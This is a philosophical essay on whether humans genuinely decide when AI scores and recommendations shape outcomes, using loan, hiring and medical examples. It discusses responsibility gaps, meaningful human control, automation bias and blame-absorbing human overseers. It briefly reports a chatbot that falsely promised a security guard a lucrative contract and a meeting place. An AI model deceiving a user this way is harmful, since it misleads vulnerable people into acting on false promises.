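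Susienka's main examples are professionals whose roles already give them duties to specific people. A judge owes justice and respect to the defendant in her courtroom. A court that used the same unbiased AI system for everyone would treat defendants equally, but no judge would have recognized any of them as a human being of equal worth in a vulnerable position. Doctors owe care to their own patients, and a doctor who only passes on a system's conclusion about treatment hasn't taken up that duty. Susienka sets aside weapons and self-driving cars, where a person often has too little time to take over.

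Susienka also thinks citizens owe something to one another, and she is concerned about the people who hand decisions over. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, she argues that democracy depends on people having a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to a person in front of her may start to ask whether the law is right. If a system applies the law, that question comes up less often, and people get less practice at asking it. Susienka mentions a 2021 poll in which over half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and takes this as a reason to reflect on why people trust each other so little.

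Her weakest supporting argument is that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them, and that a probability gives no information about an individual case. But doctors also rely on what happened to earlier patients, and nobody thinks this stops them from treating each patient as a person. If statistics are a problem, it must be because nobody looks beyond them, which is again a reason to have someone who answers for the action.

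The most serious objection is that the defendant may not want a human judge. If the AI system makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a human judge means that some people will go to prison who would otherwise have gone home, and it is hard to see how that respects them. Susienka concedes that someone from a group the courts have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't stop them from having one. She also accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall. But she argues that something of moral value is lost even then, and that in at least some cases the loss is serious enough to justify a right to a human decision.

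That leaves open how much the loss counts against a gain in accuracy. Susienka wants public deliberation to settle where human decisions deserve protection. She expects the protected cases to involve liberty, health and relationships, so an ordinary loan may not qualify. She also wouldn't be satisfied with an officer who merely signs off on the score, because she thinks reporting an output is different from making a decision. Some propose that humans check AI outputs and override the bad ones, but she argues that people under pressure to conform would seldom do so.

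### Control without a decision each time

A different approach, called "meaningful human control", keeps humans responsible without requiring them to decide every case. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where militaries commonly require an operator in the "kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this requirement too loose because the operator may know little, have very little time, and be influenced by how the machine presents its information.

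In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility to describe what better control would require. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The system includes more than the software. For a self-driving car, Kozlovski explains, it includes the traffic environment and the laws that govern it. For the bank, it would include the scoring software, the staff and the appeals procedure. If an applicant missed two payments because she was in hospital, a fair lender would treat her differently from someone who forgot to pay. If nothing in the bank's system could detect that difference, the system doesn't meet the tracking condition.

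Tracing requires that every outcome can be followed back to at least one person who helped design or operate the system. That person must understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for how it behaves. Naming someone after an accident doesn't meet this requirement. Kozlovski's example is the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Uber couldn't have achieved tracing simply by designating the safety driver as responsible. The responsible person would have needed the right training and a system designed to let her act on her responsibility.

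Neither condition requires a human decision before each action. According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, this kind of control depends more on how well the machine's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons, and changes when those reasons change, than on a causal link between controller and machine. So a bank could meet both conditions while paying out loans automatically, provided that applicants could explain their missed payments and a credit manager understood the scoring system and accepted responsibility for it. A bank could also fail both conditions even if an officer clicked on every file.

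This is a serious problem for the argument from responsibility. If this kind of control is enough, someone can answer for an action without the human decision that the standard model places right before it.

A defender of the standard model can reply that reasons sometimes don't settle a choice. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but calling them exactly equal would be odd. A system could identify and weigh every relevant reason in such a case and still have no basis for an answer. Kozlovski examines three proposals for how a system might track reasons and argues that none of them solves this problem. Ruth Chang, another philosopher he discusses, thinks that a person can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason to prefer it. If she is right, a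 human can do something in these cases that tracking reasons can't replace. But this supports human decisions only in closely balanced cases, and few of a bank's loan decisions will be closely balanced.

### When the human can't assess the output

The argument from responsibility also depends on the human meeting the knowledge condition, and a person who sees only a score often can't. Baum and co-authors show this with a fictional personnel manager, Herbert, who uses an AI system to screen job applicants. Because the system is biased against Black women, it recommends rejecting an applicant named April. Herbert has good reason to trust the accredited system, so he follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. He therefore isn't to blame for the discrimination, and the responsibility gap he was supposed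 to close remains.

Kozlovski extends the point to the other senses of responsibility. Herbert can explain why he followed the recommendation, but not why the system made it, so he can't properly answer for the discrimination and is more like a messenger. The rejection also doesn't reveal anything about his values. The loan officer is in the same position with the applicant who scored 0.64.

Baum and co-authors answer that the system has to supply its reasons. If Herbert already agrees with a recommendation, it adds little to his own judgment. A recommendation matters most when he disagrees with it, but that is also when it is least useful without reasons. If he thinks April belongs on the shortlist and the system doesn't include her, he can't tell whether its recommendation is based on something he missed or on bias, so his choice is arbitrary either way. He could resolve the disagreement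 if he knew which facts the system relied on and how much weight it gave them. Even a harmless-looking list that included April's university, hobbies and postcode might make him suspicious.

This would help the loan officer a great deal if the reasons were the real ones. Many AI systems don't store their reasons in a form that people can read. One method Baum and co-authors suggest is to build a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases, and to take the reasons from that. The officer would then know why the simpler model would have refused the applicant, but the bank's system may have refused for a different reason. Santoni de Sio, in a passage Kozlovski quotes, writes that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. He considers it one part of a larger strategy, and relying on it too heavily risks treating a social problem as a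 technical one.

### Blame without control

An officer who lacks knowledge or control may still get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the human absorbs the blame for a technology's failure the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Danaher reports Elish's argument that autonomous driving systems can lead people to unfairly blame users, who typically have no say in how such systems are designed or run, while the companies that own and control the technology escape blame.

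Karen Yeung made the same point about human oversight in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which Susienka quotes. Yeung wrote that people who supervise AI systems may be reluctant to intervene, and that they risk becoming "largely totemic humans" whose main job is to take the blame. Suppose the loan officer has ninety seconds for each file and has to write a report whenever he departs from the score. He has the formal power to approve the woman who scored 0.64. If he refuses her and the case reaches the newspapers, the bank can say that a human made the decision.

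A defender of the standard model can reply that this is an abuse of the model. The argument from responsibility calls for a person who meets the conditions of responsibility, not someone convenient to blame, so the remedy is to give the officer more time and real authority. The reply is right, but the remedy makes the model much more expensive, since banks use these systems partly to save their officers' time. It also means that one can't tell from the workflow whether a responsibility gap has been closed, because the workflow looks the same whether the officer makes a genuine decision or serves as a crumple zone.

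### Too many people to answer

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, disputes the idea that responsibility goes missing and thinks there is too much of it. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but people would be appalled if he said that the accident had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and assure them that he took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. On his account, a person who caused or contributed to a harm is answerable for it, even if she was not at fault, provided she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

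With AI systems, many people meet this description. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software, which occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds the car up. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software error and the poor grip together cause a crash. Neither Carol nor Dan is to blame, but both contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against accidents, so both must answer to the people who were hurt. The testers, regulators and interface designers may have to as well. Kiener borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's image that responsibility isn't a pie, meaning that one person's share doesn't shrink when others are responsible too.

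If Kiener is right, the refused applicant can ask several people to answer for the refusal, including the engineers, the certifiers, the manager and the officer, whether or not the officer decided anything. The argument from responsibility would then be wrong to assume that nobody could answer for the action without a human decision.

Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive, and many philosophers would reject his starting point. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so on his view the lorry driver isn't answerable. One might also object that the applicant wants someone to blame, and a dozen sincere explanations wouldn't give her that. Kiener replies that anyone who insists on a gap must show why people still need blame once everyone involved has to explain themselves. He allows that blame is appropriate if those explanations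 reveal a fault.

Abundance brings its own practical difficulty. Nobody can hold dozens of people to account for every bad outcome, and singling one out would be arbitrary. Kiener proposes that somebody voluntarily take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable. The officer's signature could also be understood this way, as volunteering to answer for the refusal. That would be useful, and he could do it without having decided whether to refuse.

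### Handing tragic choices to machines

Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are good. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and a person fails someone whatever she chooses. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Even if she has good reasons for her choice, her obligation to the other patient remains. Danaher follows Williams in comparing this to a conflict of desires rather than beliefs. Someone who chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York may still regret missing New York, whereas someone who learns that his wedding was on a Saturday stops believing it was on a Friday.

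People cope with such choices by pretending they aren't tragic, by passing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the guilt. Passing them on often just moves the distress to another person. Danaher gives the example of content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that other social media users don't have to. A machine doesn't suffer, at least with present technology, so handing it a tragic choice could spare everyone. This only works if people accept that nobody is responsible for the outcome, because the doctor is no better off if the hospital blames her for using the machine.

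Ezio Di Nucci, whose objection Danaher discusses, argues that people who delegate a choice remain responsible for it. Hospital managers who let a machine allocate treatments chose to do so, and they would have been responsible if they had allocated the treatments themselves. Danaher answers that deciding to delegate a choice is different from making it. Two farmers can be right to ask an arbitrator to divide a field, wherever he draws the line. Danaher also thinks it would often be unfair to blame the managers for a tragic choice even if they had made it themselves.

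He also addresses the worry that companies will use machines to hide their responsibility, which critics call agency laundering. He accepts that organizations will be tempted to call a choice tragic when it is merely inconvenient. He proposes an open discussion before any choice is handed over to a machine, and insurance funds to compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

Danaher and Susienka agree that life-changing decisions weigh on the people who make them, but Susienka thinks such a decision "ought not leave us cold", while Danaher thinks the distress is often pointless. Danaher's case is most convincing for large allocations, such as dividing a budget among hospitals, where no decision-maker faces a particular patient. He is least convincing when he suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be preferable because it hides the trade-offs. Hiding them may comfort the doctor, but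 the family of the patient who wasn't saved would get no reasons. He limits his claim to tragic choices and reliable systems, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. A refused loan is rarely tragic in his sense, so the bank can't use his argument to avoid answering for the refusal.

### From "someone should decide" to "someone decided"

Even if these objections all fail and the refused applicant did have a claim to a human decision, the bank may not have given her one. If the officer refused her without thinking because 0.64 is less than 0.70, the argument from responsibility explains what was wrong with that, but it can't be evidence that he decided.

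Even if people can fairly blame the officer for the refusal, it doesn't follow that he decided on it, because people are often to blame for things they never decided. A lifeguard who watches videos while a swimmer drowns didn't decide to let the swimmer drown, but people blame him for not paying attention. The officer could be to blame in the same way, because he had the file and the authority and should have made a decision but didn't. How courts and the public actually assign blame in such cases is a separate question.

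The argument from responsibility therefore supports only the normative claim, at least where the stakes are high and the person can understand the case. A bank that accepts the argument can't prove it has done its duty just by having an approval screen. It would have to find out what its officers do at that screen, including whether they ever lend to someone who scored 0.64, and why.

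## First rival view: the AI output settles much of the matter before the human decides

Suppose the bank learns that its officers refuse almost everyone who scores below 0.70 and approve almost everyone else. On the first rival view, the AI output may already have settled most of the question of what to do before the human acts. The officers insist that they decide every case, and no loan goes out until one of them clicks. A critic can grant this and still doubt that the click settles anything.

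The critic claims only that the officer had little left to decide. That can be true even if the AI system doesn't decide in Mele's sense, just as a landslide that blocks one of two roads settles which way a driver goes without forming any intentions. The argument from intention therefore doesn't count against this view.

### Looking for the decision point

Crompton (2021) named this worry in *The decision-point-dilemma* and called it "yet another problem of responsibility" in the subtitle. AI decision support supposedly helps people make better decisions more efficiently, she writes, but research shows that it can also influence their decisions, sometimes greatly. She finds a fair amount of research on intended influence but large gaps in the research on unintended influence. According to *Who decides*, a profile of her by Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, she has seen in medicine, law and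 social work how subtle the influence of automated recommendations can be.

The loan shows why unintended influence makes a decision hard to locate. The engineers wanted an accurate score, and the manager who printed 0.70 beside it wanted officers to be consistent. Neither was trying to get this woman her loan, yet the officer stops wondering once he reads the two numbers. If the decision happens when he clicks, he gets credit for settling a question that may already have been settled. But it is also hard to place the decision at the moment the software computed 0.72, because nobody was deciding anything then.

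The AI output can change the evidence the officer has, the options he sees, the criterion by which he judges a good outcome, or the default, which is what happens if he does nothing. The score of 0.72 is evidence. If the software hid every application below 0.50, it would change his options. It supplies a criterion by scoring the chance of repayment rather than, say, the good a loan would do. A form that opened with "approve" already ticked would set a default. One system can do all of these at once, but they leave the officer with very different amounts to decide.

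### Changing the evidence

In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina calls AI a "cognition technology" because it replaces part of a person's reasoning. In her example, a parent wants to adopt an animal if it is a dog, but not if it is a wolf. She can't see the animal. Her only evidence is a percentage for "dog", which an AI system with an impressive success rate returns after processing a photo. She doesn't know that every wolf in the system's training photos stood in snow, and that the system relies on the background. The system might well classify a wolf photographed on grass as a dog.

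Babushkina breaks the parent's choice into steps, starting with "if this is a dog, I adopt it". The parent can act only on what she believes, so she has to ask whether she is right that it is a dog. Her belief depends entirely on the AI output, so she also has to ask whether the output is a good reason to believe it. If it isn't, she doesn't have enough information to choose. Babushkina concludes that anyone who decides with an AI output has an obligation to evaluate it as a reason for acting. Being ready to take the blame doesn't replace that evaluation, because a parent who is ready to do so could still adopt a wolf.

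Babushkina also makes the stronger claim that a belief based on this kind of output isn't knowledge, because it is largely luck when the belief is correct. She thinks nobody should use such a system without another way to check the truth. This seems too harsh on a system that has done well on thousands of varied photos, including many like the one in question. Her example supports a narrower conclusion, that a success rate applies only to the kind of case it was measured on. The parent doesn't know whether hers is that kind of case.

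*Autonomy by Design*, by Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), explains why people so often lack this knowledge. The paper is about autonomy, the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own, which requires both competence and authenticity. Competence suffers because AI systems rarely signal that they are failing. People can see when a shovel is broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient in an MRI machine isn't holding his breath and pause the scan. But a score of 0.72 looks the same whether the applicant resembles thousands of earlier borrowers or is the first beekeeper the bank has scored. The officer feels equally sure in both cases, and can't tell when to stop relying on the score and question it.

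The officer's skills may also fade. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Not every such loss matters. A programmer may not mind losing the ability to write certain code by hand if she produces better programs with an AI assistant. But the officer needs to be able to tell a bad score from a good one to use the score at all.

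Still, an officer who judges badly is making a judgment. His loss of competence makes him less likely to overturn what the output suggests, but this does not mean that the output settled the matter. The bank's software could partly remedy the problem by warning him when an applicant is unlike those in its training data. If an output changes only the evidence, a person with other evidence and the skill to use it can still reach a different decision.

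### Changing the options: 950 of 995 rejections

A company receives 1,000 applications for five jobs. An AI system passes 50 of them to a manager, who reads them carefully, interviews the candidates and hires five. She rejects 45 people. The other 950 rejections, about 95 per cent of the total, involve no human decision about the applicant. The manager may not notice this, because she turns down nine out of every ten people she sees, which makes her work look very selective to her.

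The filter's share looks smaller when measured by who got the jobs. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes a measure called ResQu, which defines a person's responsibility in an AI-assisted decision as her share of the reduction in uncertainty. A rough count in the same spirit starts with the 8.25 trillion or so ways to pick five people from 1,000. Singling out one group would take about 43 yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities. Narrowing the pool to 50 people leaves about 2.1 million possible groups, so the filter accounts for about 22 of the questions and the manager for about 21. By this count she settled roughly half of who was hired, though almost nothing of who was turned away.

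The count treats every group of five as equally likely at the start, which is never true of real applicants. If 900 of the 950 lacked a required licence, the manager would have rejected them anyway, so the filter settled much less than the count would indicate. The filter settled much more if it ranked people on how they answered a chatbot.

A municipality considered buying an AI recruitment tool that interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) models the municipality's hiring process, based on more than ten hours of interviews with its staff and the tool's provider. Under the existing process, a recruiter and a hiring manager each scored every candidate for a senior post on a four-grade scale, then met to agree on a shortlist. The scale was deliberately rough because both of them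 remembered their real opinions of the candidates when they met.

Brännström and colleagues compared three ways of adding the tool. In the lightest version, the software collects applications and checks the mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who meets them. In the middle version, the software's ranking replaces the two sets of human scores. People at the shortlist meeting still consider every remaining candidate, but none of them arrives with an opinion of their own. The fullest version has no meeting. Candidates above a threshold go on to tests and interviews, and no human assessor sees the rest.

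All three versions use the same software, so how well it scores people doesn't determine where the decisions are made. Brännström and colleagues argue that this depends on the structure of the process and not simply on what the organization intends. They write that under full integration, human judgment is genuine for candidates who pass the threshold but cannot affect anyone below it. They also asked whether a hiring manager could answer the question "Can I take responsibility for this decision, given how it was reached?" She could under the existing process and the lightest version, but not for candidates below the threshold under full integration.

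The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so these findings are about plans. That hardly matters for the fullest version, since a manager can't have decided about a person whose file she never received. It matters more for the middle version, which depends on how people will behave. Brännström and colleagues expect the ranking to anchor the discussion, because accepting it takes no effort while overriding it means going through a candidate's detailed scores. That prediction could prove wrong if a committee is willing to do the extra work.

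### Changing the criterion

Someone can have good evidence and all the options and still be answering the wrong question. Ji describes how institutions that use AI turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score, and opportunity into an eligibility threshold. Suppose a hospital offers extra help to the patients whose care it expects to cost the most. A nurse who carefully reviews these predictions is working out whose care will cost the most. A very ill woman who avoids doctors because she can't afford them will have a low predicted cost, and the nurse's diligence won't correct that, because nothing on the nurse's screen shows who is ill.

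Ji's larger subject is the choices people make about their own lives. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used "opting" to mean facing a transformative and often irreversible choice as one's own, aware of the life one gives up. She distinguished opting from drifting, in which a person enters a future through inertia, and from converting, in which a person is coerced into new values. Ji argues that AI can produce an "illusion of opting", in which someone appears to make a momentous choice but has really drifted or converted. For example, a student picks computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also reorganizing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get. In another case, a security guard in Guangdong spent months showing his poems to a chatbot, which promised him a contract worth 100,000 yuan and named a place to sign it. He prepared carefully for the meeting, but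 it never happened.

The two cases support different conclusions. The guard did decide to go, but on false evidence, and a human swindler could have fooled him the same way. The student is a better example of what worries Ji, but parents, teachers and newspapers have always made some careers look more sensible than others. Ji holds that a person opts only if she can understand, revise and contest the terms on which a future appears to her, and that the illusion can arise even when she has plenty of options. Many choices people made long before AI would fail that standard. Ji has good reason to say that having many options doesn't show who set the terms, but it is harder to show that AI has taken away a freedom people had before.

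Buijsman and colleagues describe a related danger under the heading of authenticity. In their first example, taken from the philosopher Karlan, a hiring manager who cares about treating candidates fairly uses a filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. Such filters can be biased, so she may act against her own values without knowing it. She still holds those values and would object if she learned about the bias.

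Sometimes the values themselves change. Buijsman and colleagues propose that such a change is authentic only if the person can become aware of it and judge whether it fits who she is. They cite a 2023 experiment in which most people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant failed to notice its slant, and they suggest that small, unnoticed shifts add up over repeated use. An officer who once asked whether a loan would help a family might, after five years of seeing scores, think of a good loan simply as one that gets repaid. He would then decide every case by a criterion he never chose. The gradual build-up is a hypothesis, but if it is right, the damage would be hard to find by asking officers whether they agree with the system, because they would sincerely say yes.

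### Changing the default

Every procedure has an outcome that follows if nobody objects, and an AI output often supplies it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli et al., 2019) defines the "control problem" as the tendency of a human who works with a reliable autonomous system to become "complacent, over-reliant or unduly diffident". In a talk with the same title, Zerilli (2019) separated complacency from automation bias. A complacent operator assumes that the system is infallible and stops monitoring it. An operator with automation bias trusts the system so much that they ignore other information, including their own senses. For example, if a system recommends approving a loan, a complacent officer approves it without opening the file, while an officer with automation bias reads about two missed payments in the file and still approves it.

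Reliability matters here because someone who supervises a bad system sees mistakes every day and stays alert. As the system improves, he has less reason to look for mistakes and less practice at finding them. Zerilli and co-authors conclude that, outside certain special circumstances, nobody should use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. This recommendation fits poorly with the standard model because it relies little on the supervisor to catch errors and instead requires a system that avoids them.

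Even an alert supervisor may follow the default because departing from it is risky. Buijsman and colleagues discuss NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids might be addicted. It screens the patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor may know that the painkillers were for the patient's dog. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises get labelled as overprescribers, and then risk losing their licences and even being prosecuted. Meyer sees a similar pressure wherever a system usually works well, because someone who wrongly overrides it causes a failure that she would have avoided by following it.

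Anyone would agree that this doctor makes a decision, since she is uncertain and weighs the risk to her licence against her patient's pain before she chooses. But she is deciding whether to go against the system, while her patient thinks she is deciding whether he needs the drug.

### The people upstream

If the output settles so much, a defender of the standard model can reply that people shaped it. Meyer argues that algorithmic decision support is a human activity throughout. Before the officer sees any score, people have decided to use AI for loans, chosen the data sources, years and regions, discarded some records as outliers, picked a method of analysis and designed the screen. After that, someone has to set the threshold.

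These choices can change the answer. Meyer describes a 2018 study in which 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. About two-thirds of the teams found a significant effect in the expected direction. The bank's engineers could have used three years of past loans or ten, and included the pandemic or left it out. All of these options are defensible, and the woman who scored 0.64 might have scored 0.71 if they had chosen differently.

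This partly supports the claim that humans decide. Someone at the hiring company decided that a filter would turn away most applicants unread, and it is fair to ask that person why. But that was a decision about a procedure. A parliament that sets the pension age at 67 also decides about millions of people it has never met, yet any member could say what the law means for a given 66-year-old. The manager who chose the 0.70 cut-off couldn't say what it meant for the woman who scored 0.64, because he didn't know how the system would score her.

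This defence also conflicts with the standard model's claim that the matter is settled at one identifiable point, because the settling is spread over dozens of choices by people who may never have met. Meyer notes that analysts often make these choices without working out how each will affect the results. Some may not be decisions in Mele's sense at all, as when an engineer leaves a setting at its usual value without thinking about it. Defenders of the model can keep the word "human" in "a human decides", but only by giving up the idea that the refused applicant can turn to one person.

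The AI output can even contain hidden human judgments. In the recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied, human evaluators score a minority of the candidates, and the ranked list doesn't show which ones, so a recruiter may mistake an evaluator's score for the software's.

### When advice informs a decision and when it replaces one

Defenders of the standard model can reasonably reply that every decision has inputs. Judges hear only the arguments lawyers choose to make, and patients hear only about the treatments their doctor mentions. A friend can change our mind about what matters in a career. Yet nobody concludes that the lawyer passed the sentence or that the friend chose the career. If influence over evidence, options and criteria were enough to take a decision away from someone, people would rarely have decided anything.

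Babushkina considers a version of this reply in which AI is one more factor that shapes decisions, like habits and social scripts. She answers that AI enters people's decisions and takes over parts of them in new ways, and that people risk losing control of their thinking and some of their abilities. But she doesn't conclude that they stop being responsible, which puts her closer to the standard model than to its critics on this point. An AI system, she writes, is "not the same as a gun at the head or a hurricane". People who use one remain free and can look for more information, so they may be to blame if their knowledge wears away.

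The comparison with human advisers works well when the AI supplies evidence but badly when it narrows the options. Suppose the hiring manager's assistant had read all 1,000 applications and thrown away 950. The assistant, not the manager, would have rejected those 950 people, though on her authority. If software does the assistant's job, the manager reads no more applications than before, so it would be strange if the rejections became her decisions. If software can't decide anything, as defenders of the standard model usually hold, then nobody made a decision about each of those people.

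So something has to separate influence that informs a decision from influence that replaces it. Meyer asks whether a bank employee really makes a credit decision if they have only the system's output and no independent information about the applicant. The EU's highest court faced a similar question in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. Meyer says that a person needs information besides the output to contribute anything meaningful. This explains what is wrong in Babushkina's example, where the parent adds nothing of her own whether she follows the percentage or ignores it.

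Having the information isn't enough, though. The complacent officer has the whole file and doesn't open it, and the doctor knows about the dog but isn't in a position to act on it. A better test is to hold the output fixed and imagine the rest of the case were different. For example, the score could still be 0.72, but with an obviously forged payslip in the file. If the officer would then have refused the loan, the score informed his decision. If he would have approved it anyway, the score replaced his judgment, even if approval was right in the real case.

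The test gives a clear answer for the 950 applicants. If any of them had had a brilliant career that the filter didn't register, the manager would still have done nothing, because she never saw the file. Where the output has changed the criterion, the test has to vary a fact that the criterion leaves out. Would the officer notice that a loan would ruin a woman who was certain to repay it? Would the doctor risk her licence if the patient were in greater pain? How real officers and doctors respond when the case and the output support different decisions would have to be tested by experiment.

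The test may look too strict, since sensible people often rely on instruments without checking them. Buijsman and colleagues point out that nobody needs regular practice doing sums without a calculator, because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. An officer might have a similar reason for following the score. Suppose he reviewed last year's loans, found that he had done worse whenever he overrode the system, and resolved to stop overriding it. He would fail the test on most of the files he now approves, though he is neither lazy nor deceived. He made his decision for good reasons when he reviewed those loans, and he is only carrying it out when he clicks "approve" on this woman's file.

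## Second rival view: human and machine decide together

Other critics think it is a mistake to divide a decision into a part settled by the AI output and a part left to the human, as the first rival view does. They think the loan officer and the scoring system decide on the loan together, so it makes no more sense to ask which of them decided than to ask which of two people carrying a sofa got it up the stairs.

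Some critics reach this conclusion by arguing that a tool changes what its user wants to do, others by arguing that it can become part of its user's thinking, and others by arguing that a machine can be a junior participant in what people do. These claims aren't all compatible. For example, the scoring system can't be both part of the officer's mind and his partner.

### A person with a gun

The idea that tools change people's aims owes much to the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999), he starts from two slogans in the American gun debate. Gun-control campaigners say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people.

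Latour imagines an angry man who wants to hurt an enemy but may not be strong enough, so he picks up a gun. If he then does what he meant to do, the gun was only a tool. But Latour thinks people more commonly end up with a new goal. The man wanted only to injure his enemy, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. Latour says the one who acts is now a hybrid, a "citizen-gun". The gun has changed too, because it was lying in a drawer and now someone is pointing it.

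The loan officer may have first wanted to lend to people whom a loan would help. He can't study every applicant's payment history, so he turns to the score, and soon he wants his approvals to match the cut-off. On Latour's view, an officer-with-a-score made the loan. This goes further than saying that scores can gradually change an officer's criterion, because it denies that there is a fixed officer whose own decision we could compare with the actual decision.

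Latour concludes that action belongs to a whole association of people and things. He writes that the US Air Force flies, not its B-52s. He calls everything that takes part an "actant" and says the actants must share responsibility for what happens.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed a related approach, usually called technological mediation. His best-known example is ultrasound in pregnancy. A scan that shows a raised risk of disability gives expectant parents a decision that earlier generations never faced. The parents still make the decision, but the scan helped create it, so mediation can give people more to decide.

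It is hard to know where to stop counting actants. Latour describes an overhead projector that nobody notices during a lecture until it breaks down, which reveals its many parts and brings in a group of repairers. The loan also depended on a database, a payslip and electricity, and if causal contribution is enough for a share in deciding, each of these has a share.

One could limit the list to things that have some control. In *Interacting with Machines*, Schmidt and Loidolt (2023) say that a hammer is not an agent, because its user controls it, but that an electric toy car steering by programmed rules is one. By that standard, the scoring system has a better claim to be on the list than the payslip does. But the standard is low, since the toy car meets it without settling any question about what to do.

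Latour's example shows that a tool can help explain why someone has an intention. But on Mele's account, deciding is forming the intention, and the man with the gun still does that. Latour would reply that this account treats the person as already formed before the tool is added. Latour (2002) later reports that colleagues accused him of confusing moral reason among human beings with the functional relations of technical objects. He answers that he has long tried to cast doubt on the distinction between the two.

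Striano raises a more practical worry in *Can artificial agents act?* about new materialism, a school of thought that treats agency as something that emerges from whole arrangements of matter, including people and machines. He argues that if no component has causal power of its own, the results of technology start to look like events that nobody can control, which he calls "techno-fatalism". He keeps the idea that systems have properties of their own, but adds that one part can direct another, as an assembly line makes workers move at its pace. In the bank, someone could change the cut-off of 0.70 tomorrow, so an account of the loan that can't single out the cut-off is of little use to an applicant who wants it changed.

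### A tool that becomes part of the person

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind. Their example was a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and looks up addresses in it the way other people recall them.

Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, applies a broader form of this idea to large language models. The four Es stand for the claims that thinking is embodied, embedded in its surroundings, enacted through what people do, and extended into their tools. Noller argues that language models help constitute human agency, meaning that they are part of a person's thinking and acting. He rejects the views that AI is an artificial agent or a mere instrument. Unlike notebooks, language models respond to what their users write, but he doesn't claim that they have intentions.

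Suppose the officer also uses a language model. He types that the applicant's income looks steady but something about the file bothers him. The model suggests that she might have seasonal work, and he remembers that her employer runs a ski resort. After ten such exchanges, he has a case for lending that he couldn't have written alone. He may be unable to say which thoughts were his, and asking seems as pointless as asking how much of a long division someone did and how much the paper did.

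If the language model is part of the officer's agency, however, the decision is still his. He is the only decider, though his agency extends further than people thought. That is closer to the standard model than Noller's conclusion that responsibility concerns the "human–AI ensemble" and can't rest with the user or the designer alone. If the man with the notebook copies an address carelessly and misses an appointment, he should apologize, and nobody would assign part of the responsibility to his notebook.

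It is also unclear why the language model should count as part of the officer's thinking rather than a strong influence on it. Something can affect every step of a person's thinking without being part of it. Noller compares language models to architecture and public institutions, which shape what people can do without having purposes of their own. That comparison better supports calling the model an influence, since the layout of a courtroom affects a trial but isn't part of the judge's mind.

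Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of the man's mind partly because he automatically accepts what it says. By that standard, a bank officer who accepts every score without thinking has a better claim to have made the system part of his mind than a colleague who questions the scores, even though the officer's behaviour could also count as automation bias.

But unlike the man, who wrote the notebook himself, the officer uses software that other people wrote. Noller cites several critics who think this kind of difference matters. Haraldsen argues that older aids such as writing generally served their users' goals, whereas many digital systems serve the companies behind them. Slaby describes "mind invasion", in which technology shapes people's feelings and actions from outside, often against their earlier inclinations. Aagaard warns against assuming that people and their tools work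 in harmony, because tools can also distract people and erode their skills.

Noller accepts that any account of extended agency has to include such conflicts. But these conflicts make it harder to treat the bank's software as part of the officer. If the vendor retrained the model overnight, it would be odd to say that the officer had changed his mind.

### Taking part without a full mental life

According to an influential account by the American philosopher Michael Bratman, two people who paint a house together share a goal, intend to act towards it, and know about each other's intentions. This makes their painting a joint action, not just something they do at the same time. Joint action seems to require two beings with minds.

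Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, argue that some artificial systems can take part with much less. Davidson held that having intentions requires a large network of beliefs. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee, for example, has to believe that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and animals seem to join in activities with others without such a network. They add that if having intentions were all or nothing, a child would have to go straight from having none to having a complete system, whereas development looks gradual.

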